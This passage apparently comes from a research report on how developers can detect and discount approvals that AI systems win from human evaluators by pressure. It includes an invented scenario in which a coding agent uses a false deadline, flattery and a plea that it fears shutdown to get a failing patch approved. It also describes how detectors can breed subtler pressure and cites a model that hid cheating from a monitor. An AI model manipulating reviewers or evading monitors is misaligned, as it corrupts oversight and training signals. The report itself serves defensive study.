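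This result is weak evidence about people. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to waver 30 to 60% of the time when the other model hit its weak points. Another copy of GPT-4o gave both scores after reading the same conversation, so an impression of heavy manipulation could easily have biased its score for the user's resistance. The correlation also comes from 65 averages, which smooth out differences between conversations. Where it conflicts with Akbulut's finding on fear and guilt, the study with human participants deserves more weight. Yue and colleagues also found that emotional pressure came mostly in the later turns, so a classifier that read only the start of a conversation could miss it.

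None of these studies had people review work that the system was trying to get them to approve, so wording could be more or less closely linked to approval than to belief. For now, a transcript test provides decent evidence that a system tried to apply pressure but poor evidence that it succeeded.

### Behavior tests

The clearest sign of pressure in an evaluator's own behavior is a reversal in which she refuses to approve the work, the system writes to her again, and she then approves it although nothing about the work has changed. Software can check most of this by comparing the two versions of the work and looking for new test results or documents. Deciding whether the system made a new argument is harder and requires a human or AI reader.

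The developer can also compare a judgment with the evaluator's usual pattern. If a reviewer approves only one in twenty patches with a failing test, it is unusual for her to approve another. But she may be having an off day, or the patch may deserve an exception. Behavior tests also miss most flattery, because someone who liked the work from the start has no negative judgment to reverse.

Quick decisions and thin explanations may be worthless as further signs of pressure. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. On a fifth of the items, the page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Their explanations for these choices were as long as those for their real choices and took as much time to write. Nobody pressured these people, so the result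 doesn't carry over directly, but it does show that an evaluator can defend a judgment that isn't hers in an explanation of normal length, written in a normal amount of time.

Nine of Wu's participants caught no swaps while working but described the trick in a questionnaire afterward. Asking evaluators at the end of a shift may therefore reveal things they did not report at the time.

The evaluator's replies may be easier to classify than the system's messages. Smith and colleagues sorted 1,927 replies to their manipulative adviser into 16 types, such as asking for evidence or refusing a request. After training on a shared set of rules, three coders reached an agreement of 0.82. Two of them had scored below 0.5 on a similar scale when classifying the adviser's tactics. People who more often went along without objecting moved further toward the adviser's aim (r = 0.28). Fewer than one reply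 in twenty challenged the adviser's motives, even though all these users had been warned that it might be manipulative, so a pipeline that relied on evaluators to accuse the system would get few signals. Going along is an ambiguous sign of pressure, though, because evaluators also do it when they are happy with good work.

### Comparison tests

In blind re-rating, a second person judges the same work without seeing the system's messages to the first evaluator. If the second person disagrees, the first judgment may have been wrong, but evaluators often disagree even without pressure. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of answers, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about law and science than about art and daily life.

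Because 29% disagreement is normal, one contrary opinion proves very little, and the developer has to compare groups of judgments. If blind reviewers contradict 29% of ordinary judgments and 45% of flagged ones, the developer would need about 140 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they contradict only 34% of flagged judgments, it would need about 1,350 of each. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per human comparison, the larger study would cost at least $2,700.

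Blind re-rating works best when the work can be shown without the pressure, as a patch can be shown without the messages around it. In a chat, flattery is often part of the answer being rated, so a second rater sees it too. It helps that the flattery isn't aimed at her, but the developer may also need to remove it before showing her the answer. If the question is which answer suits a particular user, a second rater's opinion can't replace that user's own.

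Asking the same evaluator again after a delay avoids that last problem, but it is very noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices they had originally felt strongly about, but only 59% of their slight preferences.

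One evaluator's change of mind is therefore weak evidence of pressure. But ordinary changes of mind should go in both directions, from approval to refusal and from refusal to approval. If evaluators who received insistent messages later withdraw many approvals and few refusals, and those who received none don't show this pattern, the messages probably caused it.

A second judgment is more informative if the evaluator has learned something in the meantime, especially if she had believed what the system told her. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small models as shopping assistants using two kinds of feedback. When simulated customers rated the assistant at the end of the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, until they were worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. When they rated it after seeing how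 the purchase turned out, both rose. Another language model supplied the ratings and the outcomes, but the researchers also report that people in an online study got better results from the assistant trained on the later ratings.

The outcome has to come from a source the system can't influence. For a patch, that could be error reports after a week of use. But waiting is a problem in a fast pipeline. Cursor can ship a retrained coding agent every five hours, so a three-day delay could put the second judgment 14 versions behind.

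To show that the messages caused the first judgment, which neither kind of second opinion can do, the developer has to assign evaluators at random to see the messages or not. Suppose 200 reviewers judge faulty patches after reading an agent's pleas, and 200 others judge the same patches without them. The first group approves 30% and the second 18%. The difference of 12 points, give or take about 8, is the effect of the pleas. If the pleas never led a reviewer to reject a patch they would otherwise have approved, about 12 of every 30 approvals in the first group, or 40%, would not have happened without them, though the developer can't tell from the experiment which ones.

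*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used a design of this sort. People saw an AI's prediction either alone or with an explanation of varying persuasiveness. The type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI but had no significant effect on their accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the influence.

Both groups should get the same facts about the work, or the experiment would count honest persuasion as pressure. The experiment would also deliberately expose people to unpleasant messages. Shen and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, avoided extreme scenarios and told participants about the hidden aims afterward. A developer that ran such tests on its raters would need similar safeguards.

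A cheaper version of the experiment uses no human raters. The developer takes a few hundred answers, adds a plea for a high rating to a copy of each, and has the reward model score both versions. If the plea raises the scores, the reward model has learned to favor pleading, even if no one can find the judgments that taught it to. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) proposes a related check: whether a system's answers to the same prompt fall into two distinct groups, with the biased group getting higher rewards. With 512 answers to each of 200 prompts, the researchers found a clear split for a system that had exploited its training in this way and none for an ordinary one.

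The standard measure of a reward model, its accuracy at predicting human choices, is much less sensitive. When Wu reversed 10% of the choices in a training set at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% did far more harm when the affected pairs were close calls, which are probably the judgments that pressure can change most easily.

### One exchange, scored three ways

Suppose a coding agent submits a patch that changes how an online shop rounds refunds, and one of 40 tests fails. At 10:10 p.m. the reviewer rejects the patch because of that test. The agent replies that the test doesn't matter and asks her to approve. She refuses again. The agent asks a second time. It says that the release closes at 10:30, though the schedule shows no such deadline, and that she is the only reviewer who really understands its work. She answers that she is still worried about the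 refunds. At 10:26 the agent asks once more, saying that another rejection will get it shut down and that this frightens it. At 10:27 she approves the patch with the comment "Looks fine."

The transcript score below gives one point for each sign in each message. The other results are invented too.

| Test | Result | What it identifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 6 points: three repeated requests, one false deadline, one compliment, one appeal to suffering | The agent applied pressure | Little computing, but many false alarms |
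| Behavior | Two refusals, then approval a minute after the appeal, with the patch unchanged. She had approved 4 of 80 earlier patches with a failing test | Nothing on record about the work explains her change of mind | Detailed records of each evaluator |
| Blind re-rating | Two of three new reviewers reject the patch | The approval was probably a mistake | Three more reviews |
| Delayed re-rating | Three days later, she says she would reject it | She no longer stands by the approval | Her time, and a wait |
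| Random assignment | No score for a single case | How often such messages change decisions | A large experiment |

Together these results are strong evidence of pressure, but none would be enough alone. If the agent had shown her that the failing test used an outdated tax rate, the transcript score could have been just as high, but she would have had a good reason to change her mind. If the agent had instead complimented her when it first submitted the patch, and she had approved it at once, the transcript score would have been one point and a behavior test would have found no reversal. In that case, only a second judgment or her record of rarely approving patches with a failing test could have suggested a problem.

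### What happens in 10,000 approvals

A detector that looks accurate can still be wrong about most of the approvals it flags, because most approvals are probably given without pressure. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 approvals, 2% of them pressured. If its detector flags 90% of the pressured approvals and 5% of the rest, it will flag 180 pressured approvals and 490 unpressured ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
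|---|---|---|---|
| Pressured | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not pressured | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are correct, so a flag is not proof that an approval was pressured. The detector is still useful, since a flagged approval is 13 times as likely as an average one to be pressured, and only 20 pressured approvals remain among the 9,330 it did not flag.

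Nobody has measured the true share, so the 2% is an assumption. The error rates are realistic, at least for easy cases. Akbulut's classifier was right about 92.8% of the cues it reported in the clear examples, but its published scores imply that nearly 40% of those examples contained a cue and that it wrongly flagged 4–5% of the others. If it performed equally well where only 2% of items contained a cue, about 30% of its flags would be correct, which is close to the 27% above.

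False flags are more likely in long conversations because the classifier judges each reply separately. With a false alarm rate of 4.6% per reply and independent errors, about 38% of innocent ten-reply conversations would contain at least one false flag. A developer should therefore set the threshold for whole conversations rather than single replies.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few pressured approvals. If the detector in the table caught all 200, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 27% to 29%. If it instead wrongly flagged 1% of unpressured approvals rather than 5%, the share would rise to 65%. Focusing on riskier situations also helps. Perhaps 10% of approvals that followed at least two refusals would be pressured, in which case two-thirds of the original detector's flags among them would be correct.

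Another option is to send the 670 flagged approvals to blind reviewers. Suppose each reviewer would reject 70% of the pressured approvals and 29% of the innocent ones, the latter figure being the experts' rate of disagreement. With one review each, 126 pressured and 142 innocent approvals would be rejected, so 47% of the rejected approvals would be pressured. A majority vote of three independent reviewers would reject about 141 pressured and 100 innocent approvals, raising that share to 59%, but it would take 2,010 reviews. The gain from the two extra reviewers would probably be smaller in practice, because real reviewers tend to disagree about the same difficult items.

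### Disagreement, warmth and privacy

These calculations assume that somebody knows which approvals were pressured, but in practice the labels are disputed. "We need a decision tonight" can be a false deadline or a plain fact, and the wording is the same either way. When Akbulut and colleagues had experts review a small number of difficult replies, the experts' agreement with the classifier was 0.15 and their agreement with ordinary people was −0.046, where 0 is chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier captured something more stable than lay opinion, but 0.15 is very low. The people who labeled conversations for *CogManip* used the scale so differently that its researchers had to adjust for each person's habits before comparing their ratings with the AI judge's. After that adjustment, the correlation was 0.459.

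A developer can reduce disagreement among labelers by asking narrower questions. For example, labelers are more likely to agree on whether the agent asked again after a refusal than on whether it was manipulative. Where they still disagree, the developer should record all their answers, because a majority vote would make a doubtful case look certain.

Warmth is especially easy to mislabel. *CogManip* instructed its judge to count even "one extra empathetic sentence" as manipulation if the model had planned it, and to be reluctant to give a score of zero. A pipeline with that rule would flag much ordinary kindness. Norms of kindness also vary between cultures, as do ways of saying no. An evaluator who writes "perhaps we could look at this later" may be refusing, and software that counts only explicit refusals would miss it.

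None of the four detection studies measured whether classifiers make more mistakes with some cultures than others. But in Akbulut's experiments, responses from participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, participants in India changed their beliefs less in the model's direction but were more willing to act. Developers should measure false alarms separately for each language and country, because a detector tuned on American conversations could discard a disproportionate share of feedback from other groups.

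All these tests require watching evaluators closely. Users may have discussed their health or marriage in the conversation they are rating, and a record of how often a paid rater gives in to pressure could affect whether she gets more work. The developer can limit the intrusion without losing much. When Shen's group gave the four models each person's demographic details and personality scores, only one model predicted belief change noticeably better, and GPT-4o did slightly worse. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants extracted profiles from their own ChatGPT accounts and could edit them before use, and the researchers did not upload participants' full conversation histories.

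The system in training should never have access to records of which evaluators give in under pressure. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models used notes about users' characters to work out whom they could manipulate. A file listing which evaluators yield to pleading, and after how many requests, would be even more useful for that purpose.

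## How much should a pressured approval count?

A pressured approval usually deserves some weight, but less than a free one. How much depends on how often evaluators under that kind of pressure approve good work and bad work. If they approve both equally often, the approval is no evidence that the work is good. A refusal under pressure is stronger evidence than an ordinary refusal, so a developer should not discount it.

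### The weight of one approval

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the weight. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that the work is good divided by the chance that it is bad:

odds after an approval = odds before it × P(approve | good) / P(approve | bad)

P(approve | good) is the share of good work that evaluators approve, and P(approve | bad) is the share of bad work they approve. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. For confessions, this ratio is called diagnosticity.

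Nobody seems to have published these rates for evaluators under pressure from an AI system. The confession rates from the cheating experiment by Russano and colleagues can illustrate the arithmetic, with a signed confession in place of an approval and a guilty student in place of good work, but they are not an estimate for AI.

Without any tactic, the ratio was 46% to 6%, or 7.67. A developer who had thought the work equally likely to be good or bad would raise the odds that it is good from 1 to 7.67, which is an 88% chance. With both minimization and a deal, the ratio was 87% to 43%, or 2.02, which would raise the chance to only 67%.

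The logarithm of the ratio is a natural measure of an approval's weight, because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds and the logarithms of their ratios therefore add. The logarithm is 2.04 without pressure and 0.70 with both tactics, so the pressured approval carries about a third of the weight. Three pressured approvals would roughly equal one unpressured approval, but only if the evaluators made their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all read the same plea.

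| Tactic | Ratio for an approval | Chance that the work is good | Weight of the approval | Ratio for a refusal | Chance that the work is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.67 | 88% | 1 | 0.57 | 36% |
| Deal | 5.14 | 84% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Minimization | 4.50 | 82% | 0.74 | 0.23 | 19% |
| Both | 2.02 | 67% | 0.35 | 0.23 | 19% |

The "third" is very rough. One more false confession in the group without tactics would raise the weight to about 0.4, and one fewer would lower it to about 0.25. The 29 experiments that Catlin and colleagues combined suggest a milder discount. In the earlier example based on their odds ratios, a confession to an accusatorial interrogator has about half the weight of one given in answer to a direct question. Even counting only the uncertainty in their estimate for false confessions, that half could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.75.

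The starting odds also matter. If only a fifth of an agent's patches are good, a free approval raises the chance that a patch is good to 66%. A pressured approval raises it to only 34%, so the developer should still expect the patch to be bad.

A log of the conversation allows a sharper estimate if it shows an earlier refusal. Suppose that everyone who would approve without pressure would also approve with it. If approvals followed the confession rates, evaluators would approve 46% of good work freely and another 41% only under pressure, compared with 6% and 37% of bad work. An approval that followed a refusal and then pressure therefore has a ratio of 41/37, or 1.11. It moves even odds to only 53% and has about a twentieth of the weight of a free approval. The experiment did not test the assumption behind these figures, since each student faced only one style of interrogation. Still, they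 suggest that reversals under pressure, with no change in the work, should be discounted much more heavily than other pressured approvals.

### Why a refusal gains weight

Without any tactic, 54% of guilty students and 94% of innocent ones refused to sign. A refusal therefore has a ratio of 0.57, which lowers a 50% chance that the work is good to 36%. With both tactics, only 13% of the guilty and 57% of the innocent refused, so the ratio drops to 0.23 and the chance to 19%. An evaluator who has read six pleas and still rejects a patch probably has a strong reason, so a pipeline that discarded every judgment from a pressured conversation would lose some of its best evidence about bad work.

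Signatures and refusals together were about as informative in the experiment with both tactics as with neither. If half the students are guilty, an observer who treats every signature as a sign of guilt and every refusal as a sign of innocence is right 70% of the time without tactics and 72% with both. The tactics mainly made students more willing to sign, whether guilty or innocent, so a signature became weaker evidence of guilt and a refusal became stronger evidence of innocence.

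Rotello and Chen describe the same problem in research on eyewitnesses. They argue that diagnosticity mixes a witness's ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones with her willingness to pick anybody. A witness who becomes more cautious can have a higher ratio without becoming a better judge. They recommend receiver operating characteristic curves, which plot correct identifications against false ones at every level of willingness. A developer would need such a curve to find out whether pressure makes evaluators worse judges or only more lenient ones. The likelihood ratio is still the right quantity for weighing a single approval.

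More lenient judgments can do serious damage even if the total number of errors stays the same. In the illustration, evaluators approve 43% of bad work under pressure instead of 6%. A developer who doesn't know about the pressure will think each pressured approval means an 88% chance that the work is good, when the true chance is 67%. Pressure strong enough to make everyone approve would leave no refusals to learn from.

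### A pressure term for comparisons

For comparisons between two answers, the developer can add pressure to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + λ(p_A − p_B))

The rewards r_A and r_B represent the quality of the answers. The pressure p might be 1 for an answer with a plea in it and 0 for one without, and λ measures how strongly the plea sways evaluators. Suppose A is worse than B by 0.4, and A's plea adds 0.8. Then σ(−0.4 + 0.8) is about 0.60, so the worse answer wins 60% of the time. A reward model without the pressure term would fit this result by giving A a reward 0.4 higher than B's, which reverses their order. A model with the term and the right λ recovers the true gap of −0.4. The developer then trains the system on r alone.

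If both answers contain the same plea, p_A − p_B is zero and the term vanishes. So a plea that comes before both answers should not favor either one, although it might still make the evaluator careless. The pressure does not cancel this way in a single approval, which can be modeled with a similar formula, P(approve) = σ(q + λp), where q reflects the quality of the work and the evaluator's usual strictness.

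The confession rates fit this second formula fairly well. The two tactics together raised the log-odds of signing by 2.06 among guilty students and by 2.47 among innocent ones. If the effect were purely additive, the two increases would be equal, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference is real.

More data does not remove the need for the term. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through what happens when something pushes many raters the same way. They focus on stress from distressing or badly supported annotation work, and they present its effect on ratings as a hypothesis to test, but the algebra applies to any steady push. If a fraction f of judgments come from affected raters, and the push changes each of their probabilities by δ, the average moves by f × δ however many raters there are. In one of their examples,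 20% of judgments shift by 15 percentage points, which raises the average preference for an answer from 50% to 53% and adds about 0.12 to its reward.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge that small advantage. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, at the theoretical optimum, the odds of the favored answer over its rival grow by a factor of exp(Δr/k), where Δr is the false reward advantage and k is the strength of a penalty that keeps the system close to its starting version. With k at 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies those odds by about 3.3. Real training may stop well short of the optimum.

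Their calculations also show why a large workforce gives less protection than it seems to. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgments correlate at 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much independent information as 48 separate people. The correlation doesn't change the size of the shift but makes it harder to measure. Raters who all deal with the same pleading system could easily have correlated judgments.

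### Leaderboards that already adjust for manner

No developer appears to have published a reward model with a term for threats or pleas, but public leaderboards have used similar terms for style since 2024. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the project added four features to its Bradley-Terry formula: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The software estimates each model's strength and each feature's effect together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

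Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. The adjustment left the top model in first place, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

A pressure term can be misleading if the formula omits related features. When LMSYS left length out of its formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Likewise, if a formula had a term for pleading but none for flattery, the coefficient for pleading could include the effect of flattery that accompanied the pleas.

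In April 2025 the project, by then called LMArena, extended the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using an AI classifier to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these raw win rates don't account for the possibility that better models write more cheerfully. In the full formula, the coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, both much smaller in size than the 0.238 for length. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

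Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. The project, now called Arena, thinks this is because some users asked a chatbot to make fun of them. An apparent fault in tone can be what the user asked for, so the same feature may deserve a different adjustment in different conversations.

The project has since adjusted for influences outside the answer's text. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that its software had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Loading time is a closer parallel to pressure than length is, because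 it has nothing to do with the answer's content.

These leaderboards show that the fitting works at scale, but they cannot show that the adjusted ranking is correct. LMSYS and LMArena both acknowledge that style may correlate with quality. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be more accurate, so adjusting for length could penalize a real strength.

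The same kind of regression can check a finished reward model. In *SEAL* (unrelated to the leaderboard), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had a language model label texts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for 2 qualities that training was meant to reward, harmlessness and helpfulness, and 17 that it wasn't, then measured how much each quality added to the reward. Other things being equal, an earlier version of the reward model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, and the version trained on the dataset scored them 2.09 points higher. But eloquence still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40. A developer could add pleading and praise of the evaluator to the list of unwanted qualities and check whether either raises the reward.

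### Scoring the raters

A different approach weights each rater by her record. The usual starting point is Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which *PEBS* (2026) describes as canonical. It represents each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer when each answer is correct. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers in advance. It starts with the majority's answers, estimates every rater's error rates from them, uses those rates to improve its estimates of the correct answers, and repeats until the numbers settle. For approvals, each rater's table contains the two rates that Bayes' rule requires.

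Recent work applies this idea to AI training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates raters' confusion matrices together with the true preferences, then weights the training by the raters' reliability. *PEBS* adjusts the reward model to how each rater uses the scale. Because many raters supply only a few judgments, it pulls each rater's adjustment toward the group's so that a few odd ratings don't have too much influence. It needs a stable identifier for each rater.

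Simpler models give each rater a single number, β, for reliability or expertise, and multiply the quality gap by it:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that β is usually fixed across all contexts, although someone may be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others. Pressured feedback poses a worse problem, because a low β pulls the result toward 50%, but no positive β can make the worse answer win more than half the time. With a gap of −0.4 and a β of 0.5, answer A wins 45% of comparisons. If pressure makes A win 60%, it has biased the feedback toward A, which a model of careless raters cannot represent.

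Dawid and Skene's model can represent a rater's bias, but it assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose three reviewers judge the same faulty patches, and the agent wears down the same two every time. The software will infer from the majority that the patches are good and give the lowest score to the one reviewer who was right. A developer could reduce this risk by treating each person as two raters, one for ordinary judgments and one for judgments made under pressure. The software could then detect that an otherwise careful reviewer approves almost anything after the sixth request. It would still need enough unpressured judgments of the same work to determine which patches were good.

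Another option is to search for suspicious records directly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples (39%) as noisy. It also stresses that noise depends on the item, since complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A high noise estimate is therefore hard to interpret. Even experts often disagree without any pressure, so many of the flagged judgments may be legitimate minority opinions.

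Sometimes an evaluator may have no underlying preference to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations carry a strong signal, some carry a weak one that depends on how the question is asked, and some carry none, and that the field lacks tools for telling them apart. An evaluator with no settled view of two poems is easy to sway, and there may be no fact about which one she would "really" have preferred. A likelihood ratio makes most sense for work whose quality doesn't depend on the evaluator's reaction, such as code.

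### When weak work comes with more pressure

The main difficulty is that a system may press hardest for approval when its work is weak. An agent whose patch passes every test has little reason to plead. If pressure and poor quality tend to occur together, a developer relying on ordinary records can badly misjudge how pressure affects approval.

The confession rates can illustrate this too. Suppose an agent always uses both tactics when a patch is bad and never presses evaluators about good ones. The pressure raises approvals of bad patches from 6% to 43%, while evaluators approve 46% of the good patches without it. A developer who compared the two kinds of conversation would find slightly fewer approvals under pressure and might conclude that pressure has no effect.

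In the formula for approvals, suppose the quality term falls by c for each unit of pressure, so that q = a − cp. Then

log-odds of approval = a − cp + λp = a + (λ − c)p

The records determine only the difference λ − c. An effect of 0.8 with a quality loss of 0.8 produces the same data as no effect and no loss, so collecting more records would not distinguish the two cases. A reward model that can estimate part of the quality from the work itself reduces the problem, but the part it misses still distorts the estimate of λ.

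Discounting can also go too far, since agreement is often warranted. When users made valid claims about their own actions and work, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that HH-RLHF favored the more agreeable answer by 15.1 points and Chatbot Arena by 11.5. A formula that treated all agreement as a result of pressure would remove much of this deserved credit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing the data by whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user was to correction and what the claim was about, then reweighting it so that the push toward agreement is not concentrated where answers ought to correct the user.

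If a system presses harder for weak work, the pressure is evidence that the work is weak. Suppose it pleads for 10% of its good patches and 40% of its bad ones. A plea then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which lowers the chance that a patch is good from 50% to 20%. Using the confession rates, the evaluator's approval then raises it to 34%. The approval still counts in the patch's favor, but the developer ends up more doubtful than if there had been no plea and no approval.

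To estimate λ, the developer needs pressure that does not depend on the quality of the work. This requires either randomly assigning which evaluators see the messages or collecting blind ratings of the same work. In the invented trial described earlier, pleas raised approvals of faulty patches from 18% to 30%, which gives a λ of about 0.67, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 1.1. Even with 400 reviews, the correction would be rough, and the trial would measure the effect only for faulty patches.

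Arena already runs a large randomized experiment on AI agents. It assigns a model at random to each session and estimates how much each model improves results such as users' approvals and praise. Random assignment keeps a model from scoring well only because it got easier tasks. But this method would not expose a model that won approvals by pleading, because pleading is part of that model's behavior and would raise its score. To isolate the effect of pleas, Arena would have to randomize whether users saw them.

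A separate measure of quality also helps. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by preference. If the developer knows how accurate the answers are, it can compare pressured and unpressured judgments of equally accurate ones. But accuracy is only part of what makes an answer good, and the other parts can still be correlated with pressure.

An estimate of λ may not hold over time or in other settings. In August 2025, Arena returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A system in training also changes what it says from one version to the next. And a single λ describes an average evaluator. If pleas strongly sway 2% of evaluators and don't affect the rest, the average effect is close to zero, and the correction will miss the people the system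 can manipulate.

### Weighting or exclusion

Giving pressured comparisons less weight reduces their influence but does not change which answer they favor. The table shows the reward gap a model would learn in the earlier example, where answer A is worse by 0.4 but wins 60% of comparisons when its plea is present.

| Share of comparisons with the plea | All count equally | Pressured ones count a third | Pressured ones excluded |
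|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.32 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| 90% | +0.32 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 100% | +0.40 | +0.40 | No data |

If every comparison is pressured, a weight of a third changes nothing, because it reduces the influence of every record equally. Weighting works only if there are enough free judgments of similar answers to outweigh the pressured ones. Excluding the pressured comparisons gives the right gap whenever free judgments exist, but with only 10% of the data left, the margin of error would be about three times as large. The pressure term gives −0.40 in every row if λ is right. In the last row, λ has to come from a separate experiment, and an estimate of 0.4 instead of 0.8 would make the two answers look equally good.

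Exclusion therefore seems the better choice for comparisons when pressure is rare, free judgments are plentiful and nobody has measured λ. It also suits judgments that carry almost no information, such as approvals given after the rater had repeatedly rejected the same unchanged work. Arena, for example, adjusts for the effects of length and position, but since September 2025 it has excluded votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns because it considers those votes arbitrary.

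Excluding single approvals is trickier. If a developer drops pressured approvals but keeps pressured refusals, only refusals remain from those conversations, and good work will look as bad as bad work. Replacing each judgment with a probability avoids this. Using the confession rates, a pressured approval would enter the training data as a 67% chance of good work and a pressured refusal as a 19% chance. If half of the work is good, these probabilities average 50% across all the pressured judgments, as they should.

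The discount should also allow for the detector's mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 approvals, only 27% of the flagged ones were actually pressured. If the chance that the work is good is 67% after a pressured approval and 88% after a free one, it is about 83% after a flagged one, which gives a flagged approval roughly three-quarters of the full weight. Applying the whole discount to every flagged approval would wrongly discount many that were freely given.

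When an approval lets an agent act, the developer needs a threshold for going ahead as well as a weight for the approval. Suppose that letting a bad change through does nine times as much harm as blocking a good one. The developer should then go ahead only if the chance that the change is good is above 90%. Starting from even odds, one approval given without pressure raises that chance to 88%, and one pressured approval raises it to 67%. If a second reviewer who has seen none of the agent's messages also approves the change after a pressured approval, and her errors are independent of the first reviewer's, the odds become 2.02 × 7.67 to 1, or a 94% chance. On a logarithmic scale, the second reviewer's approval provides nearly three-quarters of that evidence.

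## What should be done with flagged feedback, and could the remedy backfire?

When a detector flags an approval as possibly pressured, the best response is usually to have someone who hasn't seen the system's messages judge the work again. Dropping the approval is a reasonable substitute that takes less effort, and penalizing the system is the riskiest choice. Any of these can backfire if it depends on the detector, because pressure that the detector misses is then rewarded more than pressure it catches. Remedies that prevent pressure from increasing the reward, whether or not anyone notices it, are more dependable.

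### Six possible responses

| Response | Main cost | What it achieves | Closest legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the judgment | Lost data, much of it innocent | Removes the flagged bias but says nothing about the work | Excluding a coerced confession |
| Give it less weight | Little, once someone has measured the right weight | Keeps some information and some bias | Enforcing a mortgage only up to the sum the wife knew about |
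| Replace it with a blind re-rating | At least one more review | Supplies fresh evidence about the work | Independent advice, except that the adviser decides |
| Ask the first evaluator again later | Her time and a delay | Exposes an approval she gave only to end the pressure | Affirming a contract after the threats have stopped |
| Penalize the system | Little money, but a risk of better-hidden pressure | Discourages the pressure that the detector catches | A fine |
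| Undo a training update | Everything else the system learned since | Removes the effect of feedback already used | Restitution, where each side hands back what it received |

False flags affect these options differently. In the earlier example of 10,000 approvals, the detector flagged 670, of which 490 involved no pressure. Dropping all 670 would remove less than 7% of the data. Blind re-rating would require 670 new reviews, but a good patch would keep its credit even if the agent had pleaded for it. A penalty would wrongly punish the system 490 times and might teach it to stop mentioning real deadlines.

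Asking the same evaluator again is most useful for questions about her own preferences, and least useful if the system has changed what she believes about the work.

Developers can undo an update by returning to a copy of the model saved earlier in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Deleting the flagged records afterward isn't enough, since the model has already learned from them. Going back is easiest when the developer notices early.

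If a developer can't go back to an earlier version of the model, further training may repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor that read its reasoning. Additional training raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 54.5%, though the monitor then also flagged 20.1% of the answers that involved no cheating. A more constrained version raised the share of genuine solutions from 11.2% to 48.6%, but neither version restored an honest model.

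### How a detector can favor hidden pressure

Suppose an agent sometimes pleads bluntly for approval and sometimes applies subtler pressure. A detector could make the subtle kind more common in four steps:

1. Evaluators give in to both kinds, so training reinforces both.
2. The developer installs a detector that catches 90% of the blunt pressure and 20% of the subtle pressure, and removes the reward from whatever it flags.
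3. Blunt pressure now rarely pays, so it becomes less common. Subtle pressure usually keeps its reward, so it spreads.
4. The number of flags falls, and the developer concludes that the problem is going away.

The agent doesn't need to know that the detector exists. Training simply repeats whatever earned a reward.

The table below quantifies this for poor work that evaluators approve only under pressure. An approval gives a reward of 1. Training makes a behavior more common when its reward is above the average, here 0.5, and less common when it is below.

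| What the developer does | Average push toward blunt pressure | Average push toward subtle pressure | Advantage of subtlety |
|---|---|---|---|
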